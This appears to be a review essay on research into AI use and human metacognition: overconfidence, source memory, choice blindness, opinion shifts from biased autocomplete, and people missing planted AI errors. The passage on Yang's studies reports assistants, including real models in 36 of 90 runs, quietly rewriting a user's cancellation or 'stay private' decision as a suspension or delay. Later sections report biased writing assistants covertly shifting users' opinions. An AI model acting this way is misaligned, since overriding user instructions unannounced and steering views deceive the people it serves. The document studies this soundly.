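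This result is milder than some accounts of the research suggest. Koch, for example, describes a gap between performance and self-assessment that widens with AI. Study 1 suggests the same, because its participants showed about twice the bias of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. But the control group in Study 2 is a better comparison because it worked under the same conditions, though the researchers dropped 43 people from it and only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. The 20-point maximum also left the ChatGPT group less room to overestimate (6.7 points on average, against 10.3 for the control group). When the researchers accounted for the maximum in their statistical model, they still found no clear difference in bias.

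In Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus of 50 pence for an accurate estimate, to test whether people overestimated their scores because they had no reason to think hard about them. Bias with ChatGPT was 3.8 points with the bonus and had been 3.5 without it. This is only weak evidence against carelessness, because 50 pence is not much for a task that took most of an hour, and Study 2 had no group without the bonus.

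The link between AI literacy and overconfidence is weak and has had more attention than it deserves. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's news item about the study, quotes co-author Robin Welsch as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlations were only 0.21 and 0.20, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. Correlations for the other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Participants also rated their own literacy, and someone who thinks well of themselves will tend to report both a high score and a good understanding of AI, whatever they actually know.

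### What is left of the Dunning–Kruger effect

The *Dunning–Kruger effect* is the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, while the best performers overestimate themselves less or even underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. The disappearance is difficult to establish because statistical artefacts can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern even among people who know their own ability perfectly well.

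The best-known artefact is *regression to the mean*. If 100 people would each get 13 out of 20 on an average day, and all know this and estimate 13, luck will still spread out their scores. The lowest quarter will average about 10 and seem to have overestimated by 3 points. The highest quarter will average about 16 and seem to have underestimated by 3. A graph of the four quarters would look like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though all 100 people are equally skilled and equally self-aware.

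Luck can create other false patterns. In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues replicated a finding that very overconfident children aged six to eight hold up better over a memory task than less overconfident ones. They traced it to regression to the mean and how researchers had selected the children. A child can look very overconfident because of one unlucky score, and the next score is likely to be better.

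Another problem is that overestimation is estimate minus score, so a low score increases it automatically. In Study 1, overestimation had a correlation of −0.43 with actual score, but random estimates with the same spread would have produced a correlation of about −0.61, so the result is not good evidence that weaker performers judged themselves less accurately. The maximum score adds to the effect, because someone who scores 16 can overestimate by at most 4 points, while someone who scores 10 can overestimate by up to 10.

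Fernandes and colleagues tried to get around these problems with a model of how people arrive at their estimates:

actual share right = Φ(skill)

estimated share right = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

Φ converts skill, measured in standard deviations, into a proportion between 0 and 1. Bias shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction. Noise represents how little people know about their own skill, and a value above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle. With no bias and a noise of 2, someone who gets 16% right estimates 31%, and someone who gets 84% right estimates 69%.

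In Study 1, noise was 1.01 for people with ChatGPT and 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI. The claim that the effect disappeared is based on this difference. In Study 2, the values were 1.13 and 1.53, and their 95% intervals overlapped. In both studies, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated their performance more than the highest-scoring group did, by 4.5 points compared with 1.7 in Study 1.

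Participants' scores also varied much less with ChatGPT, which left less room for the effect to appear. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 people scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they performed, rather than helping the weakest judge themselves better.

The average overestimation holds despite all of this. Regression to the mean can move the lowest and highest groups, but good and bad luck cancel out across the whole sample, so it can't make 245 people overestimate by an average of 3.8 points. The low sensitivity also holds, because it comes from comparing each person's right answers with their wrong ones. The claim that AI eliminates the Dunning–Kruger effect is much less certain.

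### Different kinds of help

AI help can change how well people judge their own performance. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people varying amounts of memory and judgment support as they made diagnostic decisions. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who worked unaided. Support for judgment made people overconfident, while support for both memory and judgment made them underconfident.

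The underconfidence suggests that AI doesn't always make people overestimate their abilities. One explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that the combined support improved people's decisions but didn't raise their confidence to match. An underconfident clinician might override good decisions or order unnecessary tests.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports another experiment, in which 300 people planned events such as a camping trip. Those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Their added confidence may have been partly justified, since people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed a key step from the AI's text, and people who relied on it tended to miss important information.

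The way help arrives may matter more than how good it is. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments on memory and problem solving, with 2,440 people in total, in which people judged themselves more accurately when outside help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it. An AI summary at the top of a search page appears immediately and requires no choice, so this is some of the better evidence that ambient AI could be worse for self-knowledge than a chatbot. However, the experiments concern outside help in general. A direct test would compare the same AI answer with and without a request.

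### Measuring self-monitoring by what people do

These studies all rely on self-ratings. In *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, Wei and Nishimoto (2026) tried to measure metacognition through behaviour instead. They had 88 native English speakers listen to 50 sentences and type the missing word in each. The program then underlined misspelled words in red, and participants could click any of them to see the correct spelling. Participants then retook the same test.

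Wei and Nishimoto calculated two rates:

viewing rate = (errors the person clicked on) ÷ (all errors on the first test)

correction rate = (errors clicked on and then spelled correctly) ÷ (errors clicked on)

Someone who made 10 errors, clicked on 8 and got 6 of those right the second time would have a viewing rate of 0.8 and a correction rate of 0.75. Wei and Nishimoto call the product of the two, 0.6, the person's "true awareness rate".

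First-test errors alone accounted for 66.2% of the variation in second-test errors. People's own reports of how well they noticed their mistakes added 0.2 percentage points, while the two behavioural rates added 6.6. Wei and Nishimoto conclude that behaviour is the better measure of metacognition.

However, the comparison isn't fair, because the correction rate counts words that people spelled correctly on the second test, so it already contains part of the result it is meant to predict. Splitting the measure in two was supposed to prevent this, but only the viewing rate avoids the problem, and its contribution was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.099).

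Clicking is also doubtful evidence of error awareness, because the program had already found the errors. The half of participants with higher awareness rates clicked on 98% of their errors on average, and the other half on 19%. That gap could reflect differences in self-monitoring or in how much people wanted to finish a paid online task.

The paper's main finding is that, in the low-awareness half, people who used spell-checkers in daily life made 7.74 errors on the second test, compared with 3.00 for those who didn't. In the high-awareness half, the figures were 1.70 and 1.04. This might mean that spell-checkers harm people who don't monitor themselves, but participants reported their own use, and bad spellers have an obvious reason to use a spell-checker. The evidence that the effect differed between the two halves was also borderline (*p* = 0.050).

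This test would be more useful without the red underlines. It would then show whether people look for mistakes unprompted, as they have to with most AI output.

### The speedup illusion

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment with 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medalists or summarising an article. In it, 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

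People in the first sample expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task and help from a highly intelligent person to save only 17. Their predictions for working alone were within 3 seconds of the actual average, but people with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted. By these figures, AI saved about 8 seconds per task, and Yu and colleagues found no significant overall difference between working alone and working with AI. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks.

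People's predictions for unaided work were accurate partly by luck. They underestimated the time they would need to process and combine information by 29 seconds and overestimated the time they would need to create content by 24 seconds, so the errors largely cancelled out.

People who used the AI also reported less effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. This is plausible, since a minute of reading a chatbot's answer is easier than a minute of writing one.

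Mostly different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the experiment shows that expectations were wrong on average but can't show that any particular person misjudged their own speed. Nobody asked the AI users afterwards how long they thought they had taken, so we don't know whether they still believed in the speedup after finishing.

The 58-second figure also comes from GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models, and from tasks that take under five minutes. GPT-4o needed only 2.9 seconds on average to reply, so a faster model would have saved little time. People spent the rest of the time writing prompts and dealing with the answers. On one logic problem, where the replies were long and hard to follow, AI users took nearly two minutes longer than people who worked alone. A better model might give clearer answers, and ambient AI needs no prompt, so the illusion could be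 smaller with either.

### Wrong about the score, right about who did the work

The lower effort ratings are a reason to be careful about linking these findings to unnoticed offloading. People who say a task took less effort with AI have noticed that they did less, even if others would have guessed the time wrong.

The ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' first study also seem to have known where their points came from. After the test, they estimated that, on average, they would have solved 11.6 problems alone and ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 alone. The ChatGPT average is slightly suspect because the answers vary more than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so some people must have entered numbers outside it. But the averages were similar, at 17.7 and 18.0, in the two score groups with no sign of this problem.

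ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts at the test. Participants overestimated its score by about 4 points, close to how much they overestimated their own scores with its help. Much of their bias may therefore have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Someone who copies every answer from a system they believe gets 18 out of 20 will expect to score about 18. Many participants came close to doing this, with 145 of the 246 reporting that they relied heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers.

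Using the AI didn't raise participants' estimates of their own ability either. Before the test, they estimated on average that they would get 11.64 right alone, and afterwards they said 11.61. Some may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. In the search engine experiments, by contrast, people did think they knew more afterwards.

Misjudging a tool is probably easier to fix than misjudging oneself. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people predicted whether an AI was right from its stated confidence. With experience, they learned to correct for an overconfident AI, and even for one whose confidence ratings were higher when it was less likely to be right. The ChatGPT users never found out which answers were wrong, so they had no chance to learn to make such corrections.

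Overestimating one's score is neither necessary nor sufficient for unnoticed offloading. Suppose one student pastes all 20 problems into ChatGPT and accepts every answer. She expects to get 18 right and gets 13, so her bias is 5 points, but she knows she did no reasoning. A second student believes he worked through each problem and used ChatGPT only to check himself, when he actually read its answer first and found reasons to agree. He estimates 13 and gets 13, so his bias is zero even though he offloaded without noticing.

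Poor self-assessment can still make unnoticed offloading harder to stop. A person who thinks nearly all of their answers are right has little reason to ask how they reached them. Low sensitivity, meaning that confidence differs little between right and wrong answers, also makes it hard to know which answers to check. In Study 1, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. A user who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many of ChatGPT's mistakes.

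## Can people tell which words, ideas and choices were their own?

People who misjudge how well they scored with AI help may still know which parts of the work they did. A better sign of unnoticed offloading would be taking credit for an idea the AI supplied, or defending a decision they never made. Researchers have looked for this by asking people where their ideas came from, by secretly replacing something people had chosen, and by tracing each decision in a conversation back to whoever introduced it.

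### Whose idea was it?

*Source memory* is memory for where something came from. For example, you might remember a joke but not who told it to you.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 184 people remembered which ideas and sentences they had produced with a chatbot. Each person came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the sea, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used the chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had used the chatbot to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

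| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the AI's idea into their own words, they credited themselves with the idea about 62% of the time. Guessing would have produced this mistake only half the time, so forgetting alone can't explain it. The participants saw only the sentences in the memory test, and they may have assumed that an idea was theirs if the sentence sounded like them. This would explain why they did fairly well when the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence, and why they attributed 36% of their own ideas to the AI when the AI had written the sentence.

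People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On a 100-point scale, it averaged 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up the AI's idea, although they were right far less often in the second case. In that case, their confidence was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

However, these people had forgotten where the ideas came from, which is different from never having noticed. When participants used AI for ideas, the program made them paste text from the chatbot and stopped them typing their own, so they must have known the source at the time. Someone can knowingly take an idea from an AI and, a week later, honestly claim it as their own. People answering surveys or disclosure forms about past AI use can therefore sincerely over-report or under-report it.

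The experiment also had no group that worked with another person instead of AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite older studies in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas after brainstorming together, so the effect may not be specific to AI. It could well be stronger with ambient AI, because accepting a suggested half-sentence in an email leaves much less to remember than consulting a separate chatbot and copying its text, as these participants had to do.

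### Defending an answer they had rejected

In the choice blindness experiment with photographs, most people did not notice when researchers handed them the face they had rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test with AI-written text. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times, they then saw only the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and were asked to explain why it was better. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

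One participant picked an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. After the swap, they praised the answer they had not picked as "specific and accurate" for saying that the morning star is the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon.

Participants may have noticed some of the other 91% of swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in their explanation, and nobody asked them directly at the time. A person who noticed might have blamed a glitch or their own clicking and carried on to get paid. Eleven of the 50 participants objected at least once during the task, and another nine described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so 20 showed some awareness.

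Wu was mainly interested in comparisons that companies use to train AI models, where an unreported swap corrupts the data whether or not anyone noticed it. For unnoticed offloading, it matters a great deal whether people noticed the swap, and their explanations give more information about this than their failure to report it.

| What the explanation contained | Swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 |
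| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 |
| Details from the swapped answer | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

In 69 cases, people looked at one answer and gave reasons that fitted the other. They seem to have remembered something of their original judgment, even if they didn't notice the swap. People clearly gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made in only 42 cases (21%). Some comments, such as "Good response. I like it", could be about either answer.

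Many of the original choices may also have been close to guesses. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences 56% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Someone who nearly picked the other answer has little reason to be surprised when it appears. The experiment gives another reason to doubt people's explanations, but its participants compared the answers themselves rather than having an AI do it.

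### The letter that didn't cancel

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what happens when an AI assistant changes the decision itself. In a role-play, 360 people managed a $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending the startup to other investors. Then the lead investor pulled out most of their own money. Every participant chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

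For 60 of the participants, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, so it stayed pending. The whole letter was visible in the chat, but nothing marked the change. Participants couldn't edit the letter, but they could send it, hold it, or ask for changes. If they asked for it to announce their exit, they got a proper cancellation, but if they asked only for a different tone, they got another suspension letter. Yang had scripted all of the assistant's replies.

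Forty-five of the 60 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. In a comparison group whose assistant followed instructions, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation letter.

Researchers then asked participants what they finally intended. Of the 45 who had sent the suspension letter, 34 said suspension and 11 said cancellation. The 34 may have adopted the AI's decision as their own, and the 11 may not have noticed what they were sending, but these answers alone don't establish either.

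The comparison group casts doubt on both conclusions. The assistant wrote the cancellation these people asked for, but 26 of the 60 also said they had wanted a suspension. Only seven people in the group sent no letter, so at least 19 sent a cancellation and then said they wanted a suspension. Mismatches between letter and stated intent were therefore more common when the assistant had not substituted anything. Participants may have found a suspension "pending future funding" more appealing once they saw it as an option.

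The substituted letter seems to have changed some minds. Of the 60 people who received it, 42 ended up preferring suspension, 16 more than in the comparison group. But because the question came after they had sent the letter, we don't know whether these people noticed the change and liked it, skimmed the letter, or adjusted their intent to fit what they had sent.

The best sign that people missed the change is their rating of how much the assistant had questioned their decision. It averaged 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 in the group whose assistant obeyed. Assistants that openly resisted, or asked permission to give their view, got between 4 and 5. Still, someone who noticed the change and took it for a mistake, or a sensible compromise, might also have given a low rating. Yang could have separated these cases by asking participants, just before they sent the letter, what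 would happen to the $10,000.

Real AI models sometimes make this kind of substitution. In another of Yang's experiments, six models each talked with a simulated founder about a company's plans to go public. The founder finally decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model's email announced a pause or delay instead. The model carried out the instruction cleanly in only nine runs.

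### Tracing who decided what

A record of the conversation can help where memory fails. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built CoTrace, a program that uses a language model to work out who contributed each part of a plan.

Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to plan a farewell lunch for 12 people. The chatbot suggests checking for allergies, and Priya replies that the food must be nut-free. The chatbot then suggests booking the room by Friday and writes out the plan. CoTrace would analyse this conversation in four stages:

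1. It identifies what the conversation is meant to produce, which is a lunch plan, and splits each message into separate actions. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither.
2. It lists the requirements for the plan and tracks who created, revised or deleted them. Here, the lunch must be for 12 people, the food must be nut-free, and Priya must book the room by Friday.
3. It judges whether each action has a direct connection, an implicit connection or no connection to each requirement, after filtering out pairs with little similarity in meaning. This gives an influence score.
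4. It adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

The formula for the last stage is

M(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = sum of I(*a* → *r*) over every action *a* that speaker *p* took in role *ρ*,

where I(*a* → *r*) is the influence of action *a* on requirement *r*. If a direct connection scores 1 and an implicit one scores 0.5, the goal-shaping in Priya's conversation looks like this:

| Action | 12 people | Nut-free | Room by Friday |
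|---|---|---|---|
| Priya asks for a lunch for 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot suggests checking for allergies | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Priya says the food must be nut-free | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chatbot suggests booking by Friday | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Priya's total is 2 and the chatbot's is 1.5, so the chatbot did 43% of the shaping (1.5 ÷ 3.5). If CoTrace counted only direct connections, the chatbot's share would be 33%. Writing out the plan counts towards a separate total for carrying out the goal.

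Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models supplied 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. They contributed more to the details, creating 33–47% of the individual requirements in a comparison that left out programming. A person could therefore be right that they had set the direction without realising how many smaller decisions the model had made.

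CoTrace can show that a suggestion might have prompted a requirement, but not that it did. Priya, for example, may have known all along that a colleague was allergic to nuts. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found the program's labels over 90% accurate, but a person reading the conversation can't tell what Priya already knew either.

Nobody asked the people in the 638 conversations who they thought had made the decisions, so those figures can't show that anyone misjudged the AI's role. The evidence for misjudgment comes from a separate study of only ten people. After they saw CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Kim and colleagues interpret this as systematic misjudgment, but participants may also have deferred to an official-looking analysis, which would be reliance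 on another AI tool. Showing some people a deliberately wrong analysis would be a simple way to test for such deference.

### Suggestions that arrive mid-sentence

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences, usually in grey text that appears when the writer pauses. This kind of ambient AI can affect what people say as well as how they say it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side or the other. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media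 shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

Few people thought the assistant was biased. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second said yes.

These answers don't show that everyone else was unaware of being influenced. A rise from 35% to 45% could come from one person in ten changing their mind, so most of the people who denied any influence on their opinions may have been right. A one-sided suggestion can also seem reasonable to someone who agrees with it. The posts are stronger evidence, because people who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

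In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues report similar shifts in two later experiments with 2,582 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, suggestions favouring standardised testing moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, so counting accepted words would miss some of the influence. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

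A change of opinion isn't offloading in itself. To look more closely at the thinking involved, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session with a similar assistant. The researchers played back each session and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking.

Writers usually think of something to say and then look for the words. In these sessions, a suggestion often appeared before they had finished thinking, and they switched to deciding whether they agreed with it. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*.

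The writers still felt in control because they could reject or change anything they disliked. They were still judging whether a sentence was acceptable, but they had often stopped working out what they wanted to say, which comes close to unnoticed offloading. They did notice some of this. Several complained about the interruptions, and one explained that agreeing with a sentence took less effort than writing one. They may have known they were handing over work and missed only how much it changed their argument. Watching the replay may also have helped them notice things they had missed while writing.

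Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People were more likely to write about topics that had appeared in the suggestions, even after accounting for suggested text they had accepted directly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone already writing about loneliness would tend to see suggestions about loneliness.

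### Unaware, or happy to accept it?

In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, biased AI text shifted people's opinions just as much when the researchers warned them about the bias beforehand, or explained it straight afterwards, as when they said nothing about it. This suggests that not knowing about the bias isn't the only reason people accept such text.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings make people less willing to put their name to AI text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues. They then received an AI version of each paragraph to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

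Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how the writers had produced them. AI help made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme on 100-point scales. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme.

The researchers repeated the writing task with 669 new people. Some saw a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge it before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 170 people, so the study could easily have missed a change of five percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

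Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't the explanation, and that writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer, more confident prose. Another of their experiments fits this account. When they selected AI paragraphs that added about half as much extremity as usual, people preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Those paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and confident than the usual AI versions did.

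However, the warnings told people what AI tends to do, not what it had done to their own paragraph. People could believe the warning and still miss a change in their own text. A shift of 4.5 points in how strangers see a writer's politics must be hard for the writer to spot by rereading. In the main study, about half of the people who preferred the AI version said it reflected their opinion better than their own version did. Some may have been right, but people who hadn't noticed the distortion would give the same answer.

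The failed warnings therefore count against the idea that people would reject AI text if they knew it could distort their views, but they don't show that people can see the distortion when it happens. To test that, researchers could ask writers to predict how readers will rate the AI paragraph, then show them the real ratings and let them choose again between that paragraph and their own. Suppose a writer expects readers to rate her support for a policy at 60 on a 100-point scale, but they rate it at 70, so she has missed a 10-point distortion. If she then goes back to her own paragraph, she had endorsed the AI's version only because she hadn't noticed the distortion, whereas if she keeps the AI's version, she doesn't mind it.

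## What do deliberately planted errors reveal about checking?

Researchers who plant errors in AI output know where the mistakes are, so they can see who catches them. This gives some of the most direct evidence of whether people check AI output, although planting errors can make people check more than usual.

### How the method works

A researcher who wanted to test for unnoticed offloading in this way would:

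1. Collect AI output of the kind that people normally review, and confirm that it is correct.
2. Put a known mistake into a set share of it, chosen at random.
3. Ask the reviewers what share of the AI's mistakes they expect to catch.
4. Let them work as usual, and record everything they flag, including output with nothing wrong in it.
5. Ask what share they think they caught, and compare both estimates with the real figure.

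The mistakes are necessary because careful readers and people who read nothing both accept correct output.

Suppose a reviewer at a law firm checks 400 AI summaries of contracts, 40 of which contain a planted error, such as a wrong date. She expects to catch 80% of the errors but catches 14 of the 40, or 35%. The 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 22% to 50%, so even the top of that range is 30 points below what she expected.

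Ten planted errors would have given a much less precise estimate. If she had caught 4 of 10, the interval would run from 17% to 69%. Someone whose true catch rate is 35% will also catch at least 6 of 10 by luck about one time in ten. The interval for 6 of 10 reaches 83%, so that result would not have ruled out the researcher's estimate of 80%.

The estimate she gives afterwards is more relevant to unnoticed offloading, because her first may describe a plan she didn't carry out. If she says she caught about 40%, she knows she was skimming, but if she still says 80%, she hasn't noticed that she was.

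She might also have compared every summary with its contract and missed the errors because they were hard to see. To find out, the researcher could give the same 40 summaries to other reviewers and tell them that each one contains an error. If they find 90% of the errors, the first reviewer's 35% is what we would expect if she properly checked about 39% of the summaries (35 ÷ 90). If they find only 40%, she may have checked nearly all the summaries and overestimated how good she is at finding errors.

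### Careful checking or blanket suspicion

A reviewer who flags every summary will catch all 40 errors without reading any of them, so the researcher also needs the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct output that a person flags. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an extreme example from a test of AI programs that check clinical notes for missing information. One method flagged 99.0% of the notes with something missing, but also 98.7% of the notes with nothing missing.

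If the law firm's reviewer flagged 18 of the 360 correct summaries (5%), she was seven times as likely to flag a wrong summary as a correct one, so she must have been checking some summaries. If she flagged 126 of the correct summaries (35%), she would have done as well by flagging summaries at random.

Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study this kind of task, combines the two rates:

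sensitivity = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. With 5% false alarms, the reviewer's sensitivity is −0.385 − (−1.645), or 1.26, and with 35% it is zero. The theory separates sensitivity from a person's *criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before they flag something. People with a stricter criterion raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

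### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave used planted errors in their experiments on cognitive surrender. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants had a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

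The first experiment had 359 participants. Those who had the chatbot opened it for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles where they didn't open it.

The 79.8% exaggerates how much judgment people gave up, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 points. If those answers affected only the 52.8% of puzzles where people opened the chatbot, they prevented a right answer on about 27% of those puzzles (14.3 ÷ 52.8). So in about two thirds of the cases where people gave the chatbot's wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Shaw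 and Nave count all of these cases as surrender because people failed to catch the error, but some may have thought of "10 cents" first and taken the chatbot's matching answer as confirmation.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for people without it. Their accuracy was only about 5 points higher on average, because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This suggests they didn't sense its mistakes. But nobody asked them how carefully they had checked, so the experiments can't show that they believed they were checking.

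Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people followed the chatbot. In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with no limit.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right.

| | No incentive or feedback | Incentive and feedback |
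|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved a puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With an incentive and feedback, people rejected wrong answers twice as often, which Shaw and Nave take as a sign that cognitive surrender fell. But people also got much better at solving puzzles alone. Wrong chatbot answers lowered scores by 11.7 points without the incentive and feedback, and by 18.7 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that the harm shrank.

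The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but two others tested them one at a time. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer to their film questions and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. The payments raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17% among people who could ask for the mostly wrong AI advice, and from 7% to 14% among those who saw it automatically. People without AI got about 30% right, so most of the loss in accuracy remained.

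Feedback had a larger effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). People answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one answer. Without feedback, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback after each conversation, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and the one that had always been right 67%. People apparently needed feedback to tell a bad adviser from a good one.

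### Wrong advice to clinicians

Doctors also miss planted errors, even though they have more training and better reasons to be careful than people solving puzzles. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points.

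That average includes the three cases with no errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI.

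Experience only partly protects people from planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

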